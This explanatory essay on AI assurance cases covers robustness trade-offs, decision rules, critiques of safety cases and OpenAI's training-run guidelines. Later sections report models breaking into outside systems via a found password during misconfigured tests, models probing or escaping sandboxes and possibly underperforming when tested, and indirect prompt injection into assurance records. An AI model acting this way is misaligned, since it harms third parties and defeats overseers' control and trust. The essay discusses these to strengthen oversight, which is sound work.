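1. The strong clue is wrong on 5% of unaltered signs, and the classifier is wrong on at most 1%. It must therefore side with the faint clues on at least four-fifths of the signs where the strong clue is wrong.
2. After the attack, the faint clues point to the wrong sign. The strong clue is still right on 95% of signs, so on these the two kinds of clue disagree.
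3. To the classifier, these signs look just like the ones in step 1, so it again sides with the faint clues at least four-fifths of the time. It is right on at most one-fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

On the other 5% of attacked signs, both kinds of clue are wrong. A classifier could get some of these right only by making mistakes on unaltered signs, and the limit of 19% already allows for that. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the classifier is wrong on at most a share *δ* of unaltered inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

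*pδ* / (1 − *p*)

At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack. In this task, lowering ordinary accuracy from 99% to 95% can thus raise accuracy under attack by at least 76 points. The conflict comes from the task itself, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, but lowered it when there were many.

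### The reply that the conflict is not inherent

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) replies that common image datasets are unlike this task. In each of four datasets, the paper measures the distance between the two closest training images with different labels. The distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Closest images with different labels |
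|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, they first set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

Their proof uses a simple classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class. If every two classes are at least 2*r* apart and an attacker changes an image by less than *r*, the image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other class, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack. A classifier could therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The proof doesn't apply to the task in Tsipras and colleagues' argument, because the classes in that task overlap.

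However, building this classifier requires knowing every image in each class, and a real team has only examples. Photographs also have thousands of pixel values, so almost any two differ a lot in at least one of those values, whatever they show. The gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence about images nobody has collected yet. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the data.

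In their experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. A related method penalises abrupt changes in the model's output. They combined it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7% and accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. On SVHN, with a lighter penalty, the figures rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved together, at least part of the apparent conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack came from the training methods.

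*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that some altered inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' task are not proper adversarial examples. If the strong clue was already misleading and the attacker reverses the faint clues, all the clues then point to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. The objection is weaker for road signs, because a 40 sign with stickers on it still means 40, however it looks to a camera.

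A team can't tell from either proof whether accuracy and robustness conflict in its own task, so it can't excuse a poor result under attack by calling the conflict unavoidable. The assurance case should report both accuracy and robustness for several training methods, so that an assessor can see what the team gave up and whether a better method was available.

### What published models achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers. In its main table for CIFAR-10, with entries from 2018 to 2024, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. These are four of the entries:

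| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best under attack, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mixture of networks, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

In 2018, the robust model was 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the ordinary model. By 2024, the gap had fallen to 1.1 points. Much of the remaining disadvantage is that robustness takes more computing, because the model that is most accurate under attack is a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

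The mixture beats the ordinary model on both measures, but it combines two networks, while the ordinary model is a single, smaller one. A larger network with ordinary training might be more accurate than either. There is still a trade-off between the two 2024 models, because the mixture's ordinary accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the other model's, but its accuracy under attack is 4 points lower.

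The gap between normal accuracy and accuracy under attack is larger on harder tasks. The top entry on RobustBench for distinguishing 100 types of object, rather than ten, is 75.22% accurate normally and 42.66% accurate under attack.

The figures also depend on the quality of the attack. One classifier scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but 73.10% against an attack better suited to its design. A team that cites a leaderboard should use the lower figure, and only to support claims about small changes to pixels.

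Language models can also have similar accuracy but very different robustness. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures whether models keep their correct answers under pressure, for instance when someone suggests a wrong one. SmolLM3-3B answered 68.5% of questions correctly and Llama 4 Maverick 67.7%, but their scores for staying correct under pressure were 0% and 58.1%. A hospital that chose between them on ordinary accuracy alone would pick SmolLM3-3B, the far less robust model.

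### Choosing between two detectors

Suppose a carmaker has two stop-sign detectors. Detector A finds 95% of signs normally and 40% under attack. Detector B finds 92% and 70%. If attackers alter a share *q* of the signs, the averages are:

A: 95 − 55*q*

B: 92 − 22*q*

The averages are equal when 33*q* = 3, so B is better when attackers alter more than about 9% of signs. Published models have improved by this measure. The 2018 model in the table has a better average than an ordinarily trained model when attackers alter more than 15% of images. For the best 2024 model, the threshold is 1.5%.

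Hardly any carmaker expects attackers to alter 9% of stop signs, so the average seems to favour A. But it counts every miss as equally harmful. An ordinary miss may last for only one frame on an empty road, whereas an attacker can choose a junction with fast crossing traffic. Suppose a miss under attack does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary miss. B then does less harm overall if

*k* > (1 − *q*) / (10*q*)

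If attackers alter one sign in 10,000, B is the better choice when a miss under attack does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary miss. That ratio is plausible if most ordinary misses do no harm and the attacker is trying to cause a crash.

The average also treats *q* as fixed. If people learn that A is easy to fool, more of them may try.

Both detectors do worse against an attacker who can choose the sign as well as the moment. B's score of 70% under attack means that testers found a working alteration for 30 signs out of 100. An attacker with a copy of the detector can find those 30 signs in advance and target only them, so B still fails almost every time. B has the advantage of leaving 30 signs in 100 open to attack instead of 60, but this matters less if the attacker needs only one.

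### Privacy, fairness and explanations

Training for robustness can also make a classifier reveal more about its training data. Yang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of training images and new images, and guesses that an image was in the training data if the classifier labels it correctly. With ordinary training, the classifier labeled every training image and 93.8% of new images correctly, so the attacker would be right 53% of the time. With adversarial training, it labeled 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of new images correctly, so the attacker would be right 58% of the time.

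A better attacker would first try to alter each image so that the classifier mislabels it, then guess that any image the classifier still labels correctly was in the training data. Under attack, the adversarially trained classifier got 93.5% of training images right but only 43.5% of new ones, so this attacker would guess correctly 75% of the time. The sign reader's asset table allowed at most 55%, so a team that used adversarial training to meet the sticker requirement could fail the privacy requirement.

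Better training can ease this conflict too. The same guessing method would be right 63% of the time for the classifier with dropout that reached 52.3% under attack. That is still too high, but this classifier is both more robust and more private than the adversarially trained one.

Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, too. Its strength depends on a number, *ε*. Apart from a tiny allowance, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy. In 2016, Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with three values of *ε*. The last column shows how often, at most, someone could correctly guess whether a record was in the training data under each guarantee, if it was equally likely to be in or out.

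| *ε* | Accuracy | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 98.3% | 100% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 62% |

Later methods lose less accuracy. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than the guarantee allows, so a model with *ε* = 8 may pass an attack test. But to prove that no attacker can guess correctly more than 55% of the time, a team would need an *ε* of about 0.2.

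Robustness can also conflict with fairness. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites research in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy and robustness between classes or groups. It also reports that one attempt to correct this, by giving some classes more weight in training, lowered overall performance. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the wheeled robot that Dong and colleagues tested, lowering its score for one-way signs far more than its average score.

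Some properties improve together. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that simpler models were more robust and easier to explain, though less accurate. A team should therefore measure each pair of properties in its own component instead of assuming that improving one always worsens the other.

### Turning these properties into claims

"The model is fair" is too vague for anyone to test. For a cancer-screening model, a team could write claims like these (the figures are invented):

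| Property | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The model misses at most 5% of cancers in each listed group of patients | A test with at least 60 cancers from every group and no misses |
| Privacy | An attacker can tell whether a patient's scan was in the training data at most 55% of the time | Result of the strongest known attack |
| Explainability | Doctors who see the model's explanations catch at least 80% of its errors | A trial in which doctors review scans, including some that the model got wrong |

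The figure of 60 cancers comes from the 3/*n* rule. The explainability claim is about what doctors do with an explanation, because a convincing explanation may make them trust a wrong answer.

The team still has to justify the groups and the figures. PRAISE, a template that researchers at the University of York and their colleagues published in 2023, helps with this. It starts from four ethical principles, supported by transparency: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The team considers the benefits and risks for everyone the system affects, then argues that they are distributed fairly. One example is an imaginary robotaxi service. Passengers get most of the benefit, while pedestrians bear some of the risk without having chosen it, and an average accident rate would not show this.

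York's 2025 BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is a template for a whole safety case. It covers safety alongside issues such as privacy and equity, and connects the ethical argument to technical ones such as AMLAS. Its examples, like the robotaxi one, illustrate how to lay out the reasoning, but they aren't evidence that teams make better decisions with it.

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform is an open-source tool for building such arguments collaboratively. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used it for a digital twin of British airspace. The twin is a simulation built from real traffic data, in which developers train and test AI air traffic controllers. The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They divide this claim into arguments about the data, the virtual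 airspace, the prediction of flight paths and the AI controllers, and set out two parts of the case in detail.

One part of the assurance case supports the claim that GPT-5 can write the practice scenarios that developers ask for. The tests vary the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, among other things, and average the results over ten artificial sectors of airspace. The pass mark is 100%, which gives an assessor a clear criterion for checking the claim. GPT-5 reached that mark when it received feedback on its errors and could try again.

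The other part concerns simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800. Keane and colleagues compared the distribution of speeds in the simulation with that in real flights. At higher altitudes, the share of aircraft below a given speed differed by up to 16 percentage points. They began by judging whether the two distributions looked similar and set no limit for the difference, so an assessor can't tell whether 16 points is acceptable.

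Keane and colleagues present the case as a map of the evidence they need, and don't yet claim that the twin is assured. They planned a workshop in March 2026 to get the views of regulators and other experts, and left most questions of security, safety, ethics and explainability for a later, larger case. Their work shows that the platform can organise a detailed technical argument, but it doesn't test how a team would use the platform to settle a conflict between properties.

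Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, adapt a method of hazard analysis to ethics. For explainability, they reason as follows:

1. The loss is that the system can't explain its choice in a way that users understand.
2. One hazard that could lead to this loss is a wrong explanation.
3. A possible cause is that the developers used unsuitable data to generate the explanation.
4. One resulting requirement is that the system must display how faithful its explanations are, meaning whether the factors they call important really were important.
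5. An algorithm measures this faithfulness.

The E-LENS platform collects evidence through checklists, written answers and algorithmic tests. Outside validators and regulators can keep sending an answer back to the supplier until they are satisfied. Zhou and Chen applied the platform to a tool that shortlists job applicants, but report no measured results and no comparison with another method.

Tracing each requirement back to a loss gives the team a reason for it, but the requirement can still be weak. A system could satisfy the requirement in step 4 by displaying a very low score, because Zhou and Chen set no minimum and let users say whether they are satisfied. For privacy, the platform asks suppliers to describe their protective measures in writing. A supplier could describe its encryption well without testing whether an attacker can identify the people in its training data.

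### Three rules for deciding

If the team has measured every property and no candidate is best on all of them, the simplest rule is to set a minimum for each property and reject any component that falls below one. E-LENS applies such a rule within transparency, which fails if the system can't be traced, communicated or explained. The best argument for minimums is that a gain in one property can't always make up for a loss in another. For example, a patient whose record leaks doesn't benefit from the model's accuracy on other patients' scans.

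Minimum standards work badly when every available component fails at least one of them but using no component would be worse. Suppose a clinic without a specialist misses 20% of cancers in one group of patients. A model would miss 6%, but the standard allows at most 5%. The clinic would have to reject the model, which would leave those patients worse off. Minimum standards also give a team no reason to improve a component that has already passed.

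A weighted score avoids both problems. The team gives each property a weight and adds up the weighted results, so every improvement raises the score. The best argument for this method is that everyone can see how much accuracy the team would give up for robustness, and can repeat the calculation with other weights.

But when properties are combined into one score, a high score for one can hide complete failure in another. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the classifier with ordinary training got every attacked image wrong, yet it scores higher overall than the adversarially trained one whenever accuracy under attack has a weight below 19%. Bosch and colleagues raise a related objection to rating organisations on a single scale, because the same practices can be healthy in one setting and dangerous in another, and the score doesn't show the difference.

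The third rule comes from British safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A team must keep adding protective measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The best argument for this rule is that it requires more as technology improves. A team that could justify a weak defence in 2018 would have to reconsider it once better training methods became affordable.

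ALARP is not enough on its own when even the best practicable component is too dangerous, so safety engineers normally apply it only below an upper limit on risk. The calculation is also difficult when the risk comes from an attacker. Suppose a better defence costs £500,000 and lowers the success rate of attacks from 30% to 20%, the product will be in use for three years, and each successful attack does £50,000 of damage. With five attacks a year, the defence would prevent £75,000 of damage, and the team might reasonably reject it. With 100 attacks a year, it would prevent £1.5 million, and the team would have to buy it. The true attack rate may be unknown, and the developer has a reason to choose the lower estimate, since it pays for the defence while other people may suffer the damage.

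The rules work best when applied in order. The team first sets a minimum for every property whose failure could cause serious harm by itself, taking into account what would happen without the component. It then applies ALARP to the risks that remain, and uses a weighted score only to choose between components that have passed. Keane and colleagues propose something similar for AI air traffic controllers. An AI controller must always keep aircraft the required distance apart, and should match experienced human controllers on other measures, such as fuel use. Human controllers' views could help set the weights between some of these measures.

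If the carmaker requires its stop-sign detector to withstand the attacker on 98 signs in 100, both A and B fail, even though B scores better under attack. Suppose the engineers then add a map of stop signs that the camera can't override, and a new hazard analysis shows that 60 in 100 is now enough. B passes if 92% is acceptable in ordinary driving, while A still fails. The carmaker should then ask whether it can make B more robust at a reasonable cost. If it can't add the map or limit the harm in some other way, it should reject both detectors rather than lower the requirement to 70 to match B's score.

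## Does a written argument improve judgement, and when does it lapse?

A carmaker that doesn't want to reject its best detector could instead write a more persuasive argument that the detector is good enough. Critics think assurance cases encourage this. They accept the need for tests and analysis, but doubt that arranging the results beneath a claim helps anyone judge whether the claim is true.

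### The critics' case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she examined the method, which had recently become popular with regulators. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one problem she identified is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

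An engineer who has to show that the sign reader is secure might drop the stickered signs it misread in a test, judging those stickers unrealistic, but keep equally odd ones that it read correctly. Each decision may be honest, but the result will still overstate how well the sign reader handles stickered signs. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

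The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his view that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

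In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed further faults, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that looked only at process. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

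Haddon-Cave's criticism is less damaging to assurance cases than it seems. He blamed the Nimrod's case for missing a danger that a better one would have found, and he recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases". Leveson's concern about bias is harder to answer because it also applies to careful, well-intentioned teams.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway and regulators are more likely to demand safety cases from dangerous industries.

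Good evidence in favour of safety cases is scarce too. A NASA-supported study by Rinehart and colleagues (2017) collected the benefits that proponents claim. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety assurance, weigh those claims against the objections. They reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities work and are worth their cost. This is a fair reason not to single out safety cases for criticism, but it gives a regulator no reason to require an assurance case.

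*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists two other common criticisms: writers get little guidance on how to construct an effective argument, and the value of a case depends on the regulatory culture. Even a very good case can't improve a decision if the regulator files it without reading it.

### Writing down the doubts and answering them

Defenders of assurance cases have responded by making the search for doubts part of the method. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence in a claim grows as the team eliminates reasons to doubt it. Assurance 2.0, from Bloomfield and Rushby, also requires writers to record these reasons, called defeaters, and how they dealt with them. The team can accept a claim only after searching for doubts so thoroughly that no credible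 new information should overturn its conclusion.

The sticker requirement for the sign reader shows how a team would apply this (the results are invented):

1. The team claims that an attacker with full knowledge of the model, a week and £500 can make the car misread at most 2 signs in 100.
2. As evidence, it offers a report from outside testers who had four weeks and £2,000 and fooled the sign reader on 1 sign out of 300.
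3. A reviewer records a defeater: the testers may have missed a better way to place the stickers.
4. The team answers by preparing ten copies of the model, each with a planted weakness that lets an attacker fool it on more than 2 signs in 100. The testers attack the copies without knowing about the weaknesses, and find nine of the ten.
5. The reviewer accepts that the testers are good, and records the doubt that remains.

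A reviewer who initially saw a 50% probability that the real model had such a weakness would now put it at 9%, using the formula for failed attacks. But ten copies are a small sample. The testers' true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 61%, which would leave a probability of 28%. If they had found 45 weaknesses out of 50, the rate could be as low as 80%, which would leave about 17%.

The team could also plant only weaknesses it could think of, and a real one may be harder to find. Calculation can't remove this doubt, so somebody with the authority to delay the product has to accept it under their own name. If nobody will, the team can hire different testers, narrow the claim or add the map of speed limits so that a misread sign does less harm.

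Eliminative argumentation classifies defeaters by what they attack. The reviewer's defeater undercuts the step from the testers' failure to the claim. Evidence that the testers had used an old version of the model would undermine their result. A published attack that fools the sign reader on 10 signs in 100 would rebut the claim.

The method also reports progress as a count, such as two defeaters eliminated out of three. A writer can improve this count by listing two easy defeaters, eliminating both and leaving out a harder third, so the count is reliable only if the search for defeaters was thorough. The people who write the defeaters should therefore be independent of those who wrote the claims, and should gain something from finding a fault. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* includes a paper on avoiding bias that covers cultural changes as well as argument design.

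Searching for defeaters probably reduces confirmation bias, but this too needs testing. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the same flawed case, including defeaters for only one group, and compare how many in each group reject it.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

An assessor has to give one verdict on an argument with many claims, so researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the argument as a whole. Experts usually give each piece of evidence and each step a number, and a formula combines the numbers. Some methods use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an expert divide belief among "true", "false" and "don't know".

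Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed these methods in 2017 and found that proponents had seldom tested them in experiments or against the history of real systems. Most proponents offered an example in which their method gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway found other examples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

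Averaging is cruder than the methods they reviewed, but it shows the danger clearly. Suppose a top claim depends on ten narrower claims. The experts are 95% confident in nine of them, but a test has refuted the tenth, that the model withstands stickers. The top claim therefore has no support, but the average confidence is still 85.5%. If the team adds ten claims about its documentation, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90%.

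In Assurance 2.0, the assessor estimates confidence only after checking that every step is valid and that the team has either answered each defeater or openly accepted the doubt. One way to estimate confidence is to add up the doubts. If a claim depends on 20 others and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 20%, however the errors are related. The refuted claim in the averaging example would contribute a doubt of 100%, which no amount of documentation could offset.

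Adding up the doubts about each claim is safe but often too cautious to be useful. If an argument has 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the sum puts an upper limit of 100% on the chance that at least one is wrong. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 63%, but an assessor would need evidence of independence to use the lower figure. The 1% is also usually an expert's opinion. A team can use the sum to decide which doubt to reduce first, but shouldn't present it alongside a measured failure rate as if the two were equally reliable.

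### When a language model drafts the case

Tracing every claim to its evidence takes a lot of skilled work, and researchers have begun to give some of it to language models. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) tests this on PATROLIoT, a system that detects wildfires using cameras and trained models. Its manufacturer, a small company, has to show that the system complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

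For each case, an agent read one of the Act's requirements and a short description of the product, searched the company's documents, and wrote the case in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence format. It produced 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a company document or other source. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that the other 49 may reveal gaps in the company's documentation. They state that the 86% measures whether an assessor can trace the evidence, not whether it is correct.

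A second, much smaller model checked whether each item supported the claim above it. The researchers trained it on the generated cases and tested it on an independent auditor's records for three requirements that were not in its training data. It was right 88% of the time, but the records gave only 24 or 30 test items, depending on the set-up, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The researchers also asked the product's owner to rate how well the highlighted words explained 60 of the model's decisions. The average rating was 3.06 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale, and it came from one person with an interest in the product.

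These results support using a language model to find documents and prepare a first draft, but they don't show that the drafts would help an assessor make better decisions. Ikhwantri and colleagues also describe earlier tools, such as CoDefeater, in which a language model proposes defeaters. This use is safer because a reviewer can dismiss a foolish defeater in a few minutes, whereas a plausible but false supporting claim may remain in the case for years.

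If a model's developer uses AI to draft the case, AI is producing part of the material people will use to judge the model. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that software increasingly helps to create, explain and authorise the records that defenders must trust. Someone who edits one file in the company's archive might change the security argument through indirect prompt injection. Language models also tend to write just as fluently when they have little basis for a statement, and an agent that approves a claim bears no responsibility for it. Dykstra recommends keeping evidence separate from the system's own account of it and assigning responsibility to particular people.

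AI can produce test results as well as text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to break out of the sandboxes, the sealed environments where the company trains its models. This may find weaknesses that human testers would miss. But if a model could escape and didn't try its best, the developer might not notice, and a clean result would be almost no evidence that the sandbox was secure. Planting weaknesses in the sandbox, as with the copies of the sign reader, would partly check for this, but a model that recognised the exercise could report the planted weaknesses and still leave out a real one.

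### What makes a valid case lapse

Even a sound case is about a particular model in particular conditions. It can stop being valid without anyone changing a word of it:

| What happens | What the team has to reopen | How it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or quantises the model | Test results and proofs for the old model | The file's fingerprint has changed |
| A supplier changes a hosted model without notice | Every claim that rests on the old model's behaviour | The answers to a fixed set of queries change |
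| Researchers publish a new attack | Claims that rest on failed attacks | Testers try the new attack on the component |
| The component meets new conditions | Failure rates measured in the old conditions | Records from use no longer match the test data |
| An assumption turns out to be false | Every claim that depends on it | A check designed for that assumption |

The team doesn't have to start again each time. After a new sticker attack, it has to review the sticker claim but probably not the claim about where the training photographs came from. To tell which claims need review, the team has to record which evidence and assumptions each one depends on.

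A supplier's silent update is hard to detect because the owner can't take a fingerprint of a hosted model. The owner can instead send the same 300 queries every day and compare the answers. If an update changes 1% of the model's answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will change. This works only when the model normally gives the same answer to the same query, and it won't reveal a new backdoor whose trigger isn't in the queries.

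After an incident, the owner may also be unable to prove which version of the model was responsible. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) surveyed products that deal with eight kinds of problem in AI agents and found none that kept even a partial lasting record of each decision for the silent retirement of a model version. The paper also tests simple rules for judging records on 64 synthetic cases. Accepting the records as sufficient whenever a trace existed overstated what they showed in 75% of the cases. That percentage is weak evidence about real systems, because Solozobov generated both the cases and the correct answers. But the mistake is easy to make, since a log can record that an agent changed a password without recording who authorised it.

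False assumptions can do the most damage, because a team may have no test for something it takes for granted. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's later stock-market filing describes similar failures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A testing partner left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off, and four models reached outside systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. While working on an impossible task, one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another party's system, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Hindustan Times calls these incidents previously undisclosed, so they may be separate from those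 disclosed in July.

An assurance case for such a test might have contained the assumption "the model has no internet access", supported only by the instruction to the partner. That instruction doesn't show that the partner followed it. A small program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address before the model starts, and stop the test if it succeeds. If it repeated the check every five minutes, an open connection of that kind would last minutes rather than hours. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which here would be the time between an assumption failing and people no longer relying on it.

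### Cases that change with the system

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to deal with this problem. With this approach, the team responsible for a system identifies the most uncertain parts of the argument, monitors data relevant to them, analyses any change and alters the system, the case or both in response. For the sign reader, the team might monitor how often cars meet a low sun. In the earlier example, tripling the share of low sun doubled the failure probability. If a change like that takes the probability above the limit, the team should restrict the sign reader until they have fixed the problem or justified a new limit.

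Monitoring catches only changes that somebody thought to measure. Records from cars on the road can show more fog or more low sun, but not an attack that nobody has carried out yet. The team therefore also needs people who follow research on attacks and try out new ones, much as Vassilev recommends for guardrails. Letting software declare the case valid again by itself is also dangerous, because the software could repeat the mistake in the original argument. An expiry date is a useful precaution because the claims then lapse if nobody has renewed the case after, say, a year, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

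Updating the case has to be part of somebody's job. Mohamad studied how a large maker of medical devices, which releases software in short cycles, could adopt CASCADE. The proposals included a new role, guidelines for design reviews and releases, and extra criteria that work must meet before the team calls it finished. With such criteria, a developer who retrained a model couldn't release it until someone had reviewed the claims the change affected.

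### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most assurance cases concern a product that people are about to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can yet make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

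The September guidelines cover technical safeguards (training that discourages misbehaviour, containment in sandboxes, and live monitoring), how the company makes decisions, and investigations of serious incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, set thresholds that block a run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

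Several of the rules for decisions address the criticisms of Leveson and Haddon-Cave. A Chinese news report by 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes five of them:

1. After the training team has written the safety case, another employee writes a dissent, which looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
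3. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security hole, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.
5. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The written dissent is close to eliminative argumentation, and the rules on pausing let the case lapse. This makes the case better than a document that people write once and file. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. Bu reports that responsibility for the safety case would count in senior leaders' performance reviews, which may help if the reviews reward stopping a run as well as finishing one.

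By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal to external use. It also said models in training should have no live access to the internet. These are the company's own statements, and an outsider would need to see the cases, the dissents and the responses to judge whether the process had changed any decisions.

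The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One suggestion is to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help an assessor. Ten escape attempts blocked by the sandbox are evidence against a claim that the model doesn't try to escape, and they show how much now depends on the sandbox.

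Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", and some critics want developers to slow down without waiting for it to mature. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting a company continue unless outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Under this scheme, auditors assess whether a model is safe to deploy, so they may intervene too late, and they can overlook the theft of a model or of the methods for building it. Westover also argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let the company continue. Their approval could then make a dangerous project look safe.

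OpenAI's guidelines can stop a training run before anyone deploys the model, so the worry about acting too late applies less to them. The worry about weak judgements still applies fully, and is Leveson's concern with more at stake. If there is no agreed way to show that such a model is safe, an assessor should be able to answer "not shown", and the company should have to treat that answer as a refusal. A carmaker's task is easier because testers can count the signs that an attacker makes its sign reader misread and compare that number with a preset limit.

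## What the case should contain, worked through for a pedestrian detector

Testers can also count how often a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They followed all six stages of AMLAS and released the code, the data and the case, so anyone can check their conclusions against their numbers. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and their case does not cover security.

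### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code works out how soon the car would hit it.
2. If that is less than four seconds away, a trained detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result. A second trained model compresses that part of the image and tries to rebuild it, and a poor copy suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. Simple rules also reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
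4. If the result passes, the car brakes at full power. Otherwise, SMIRK does nothing and leaves the braking to the driver.

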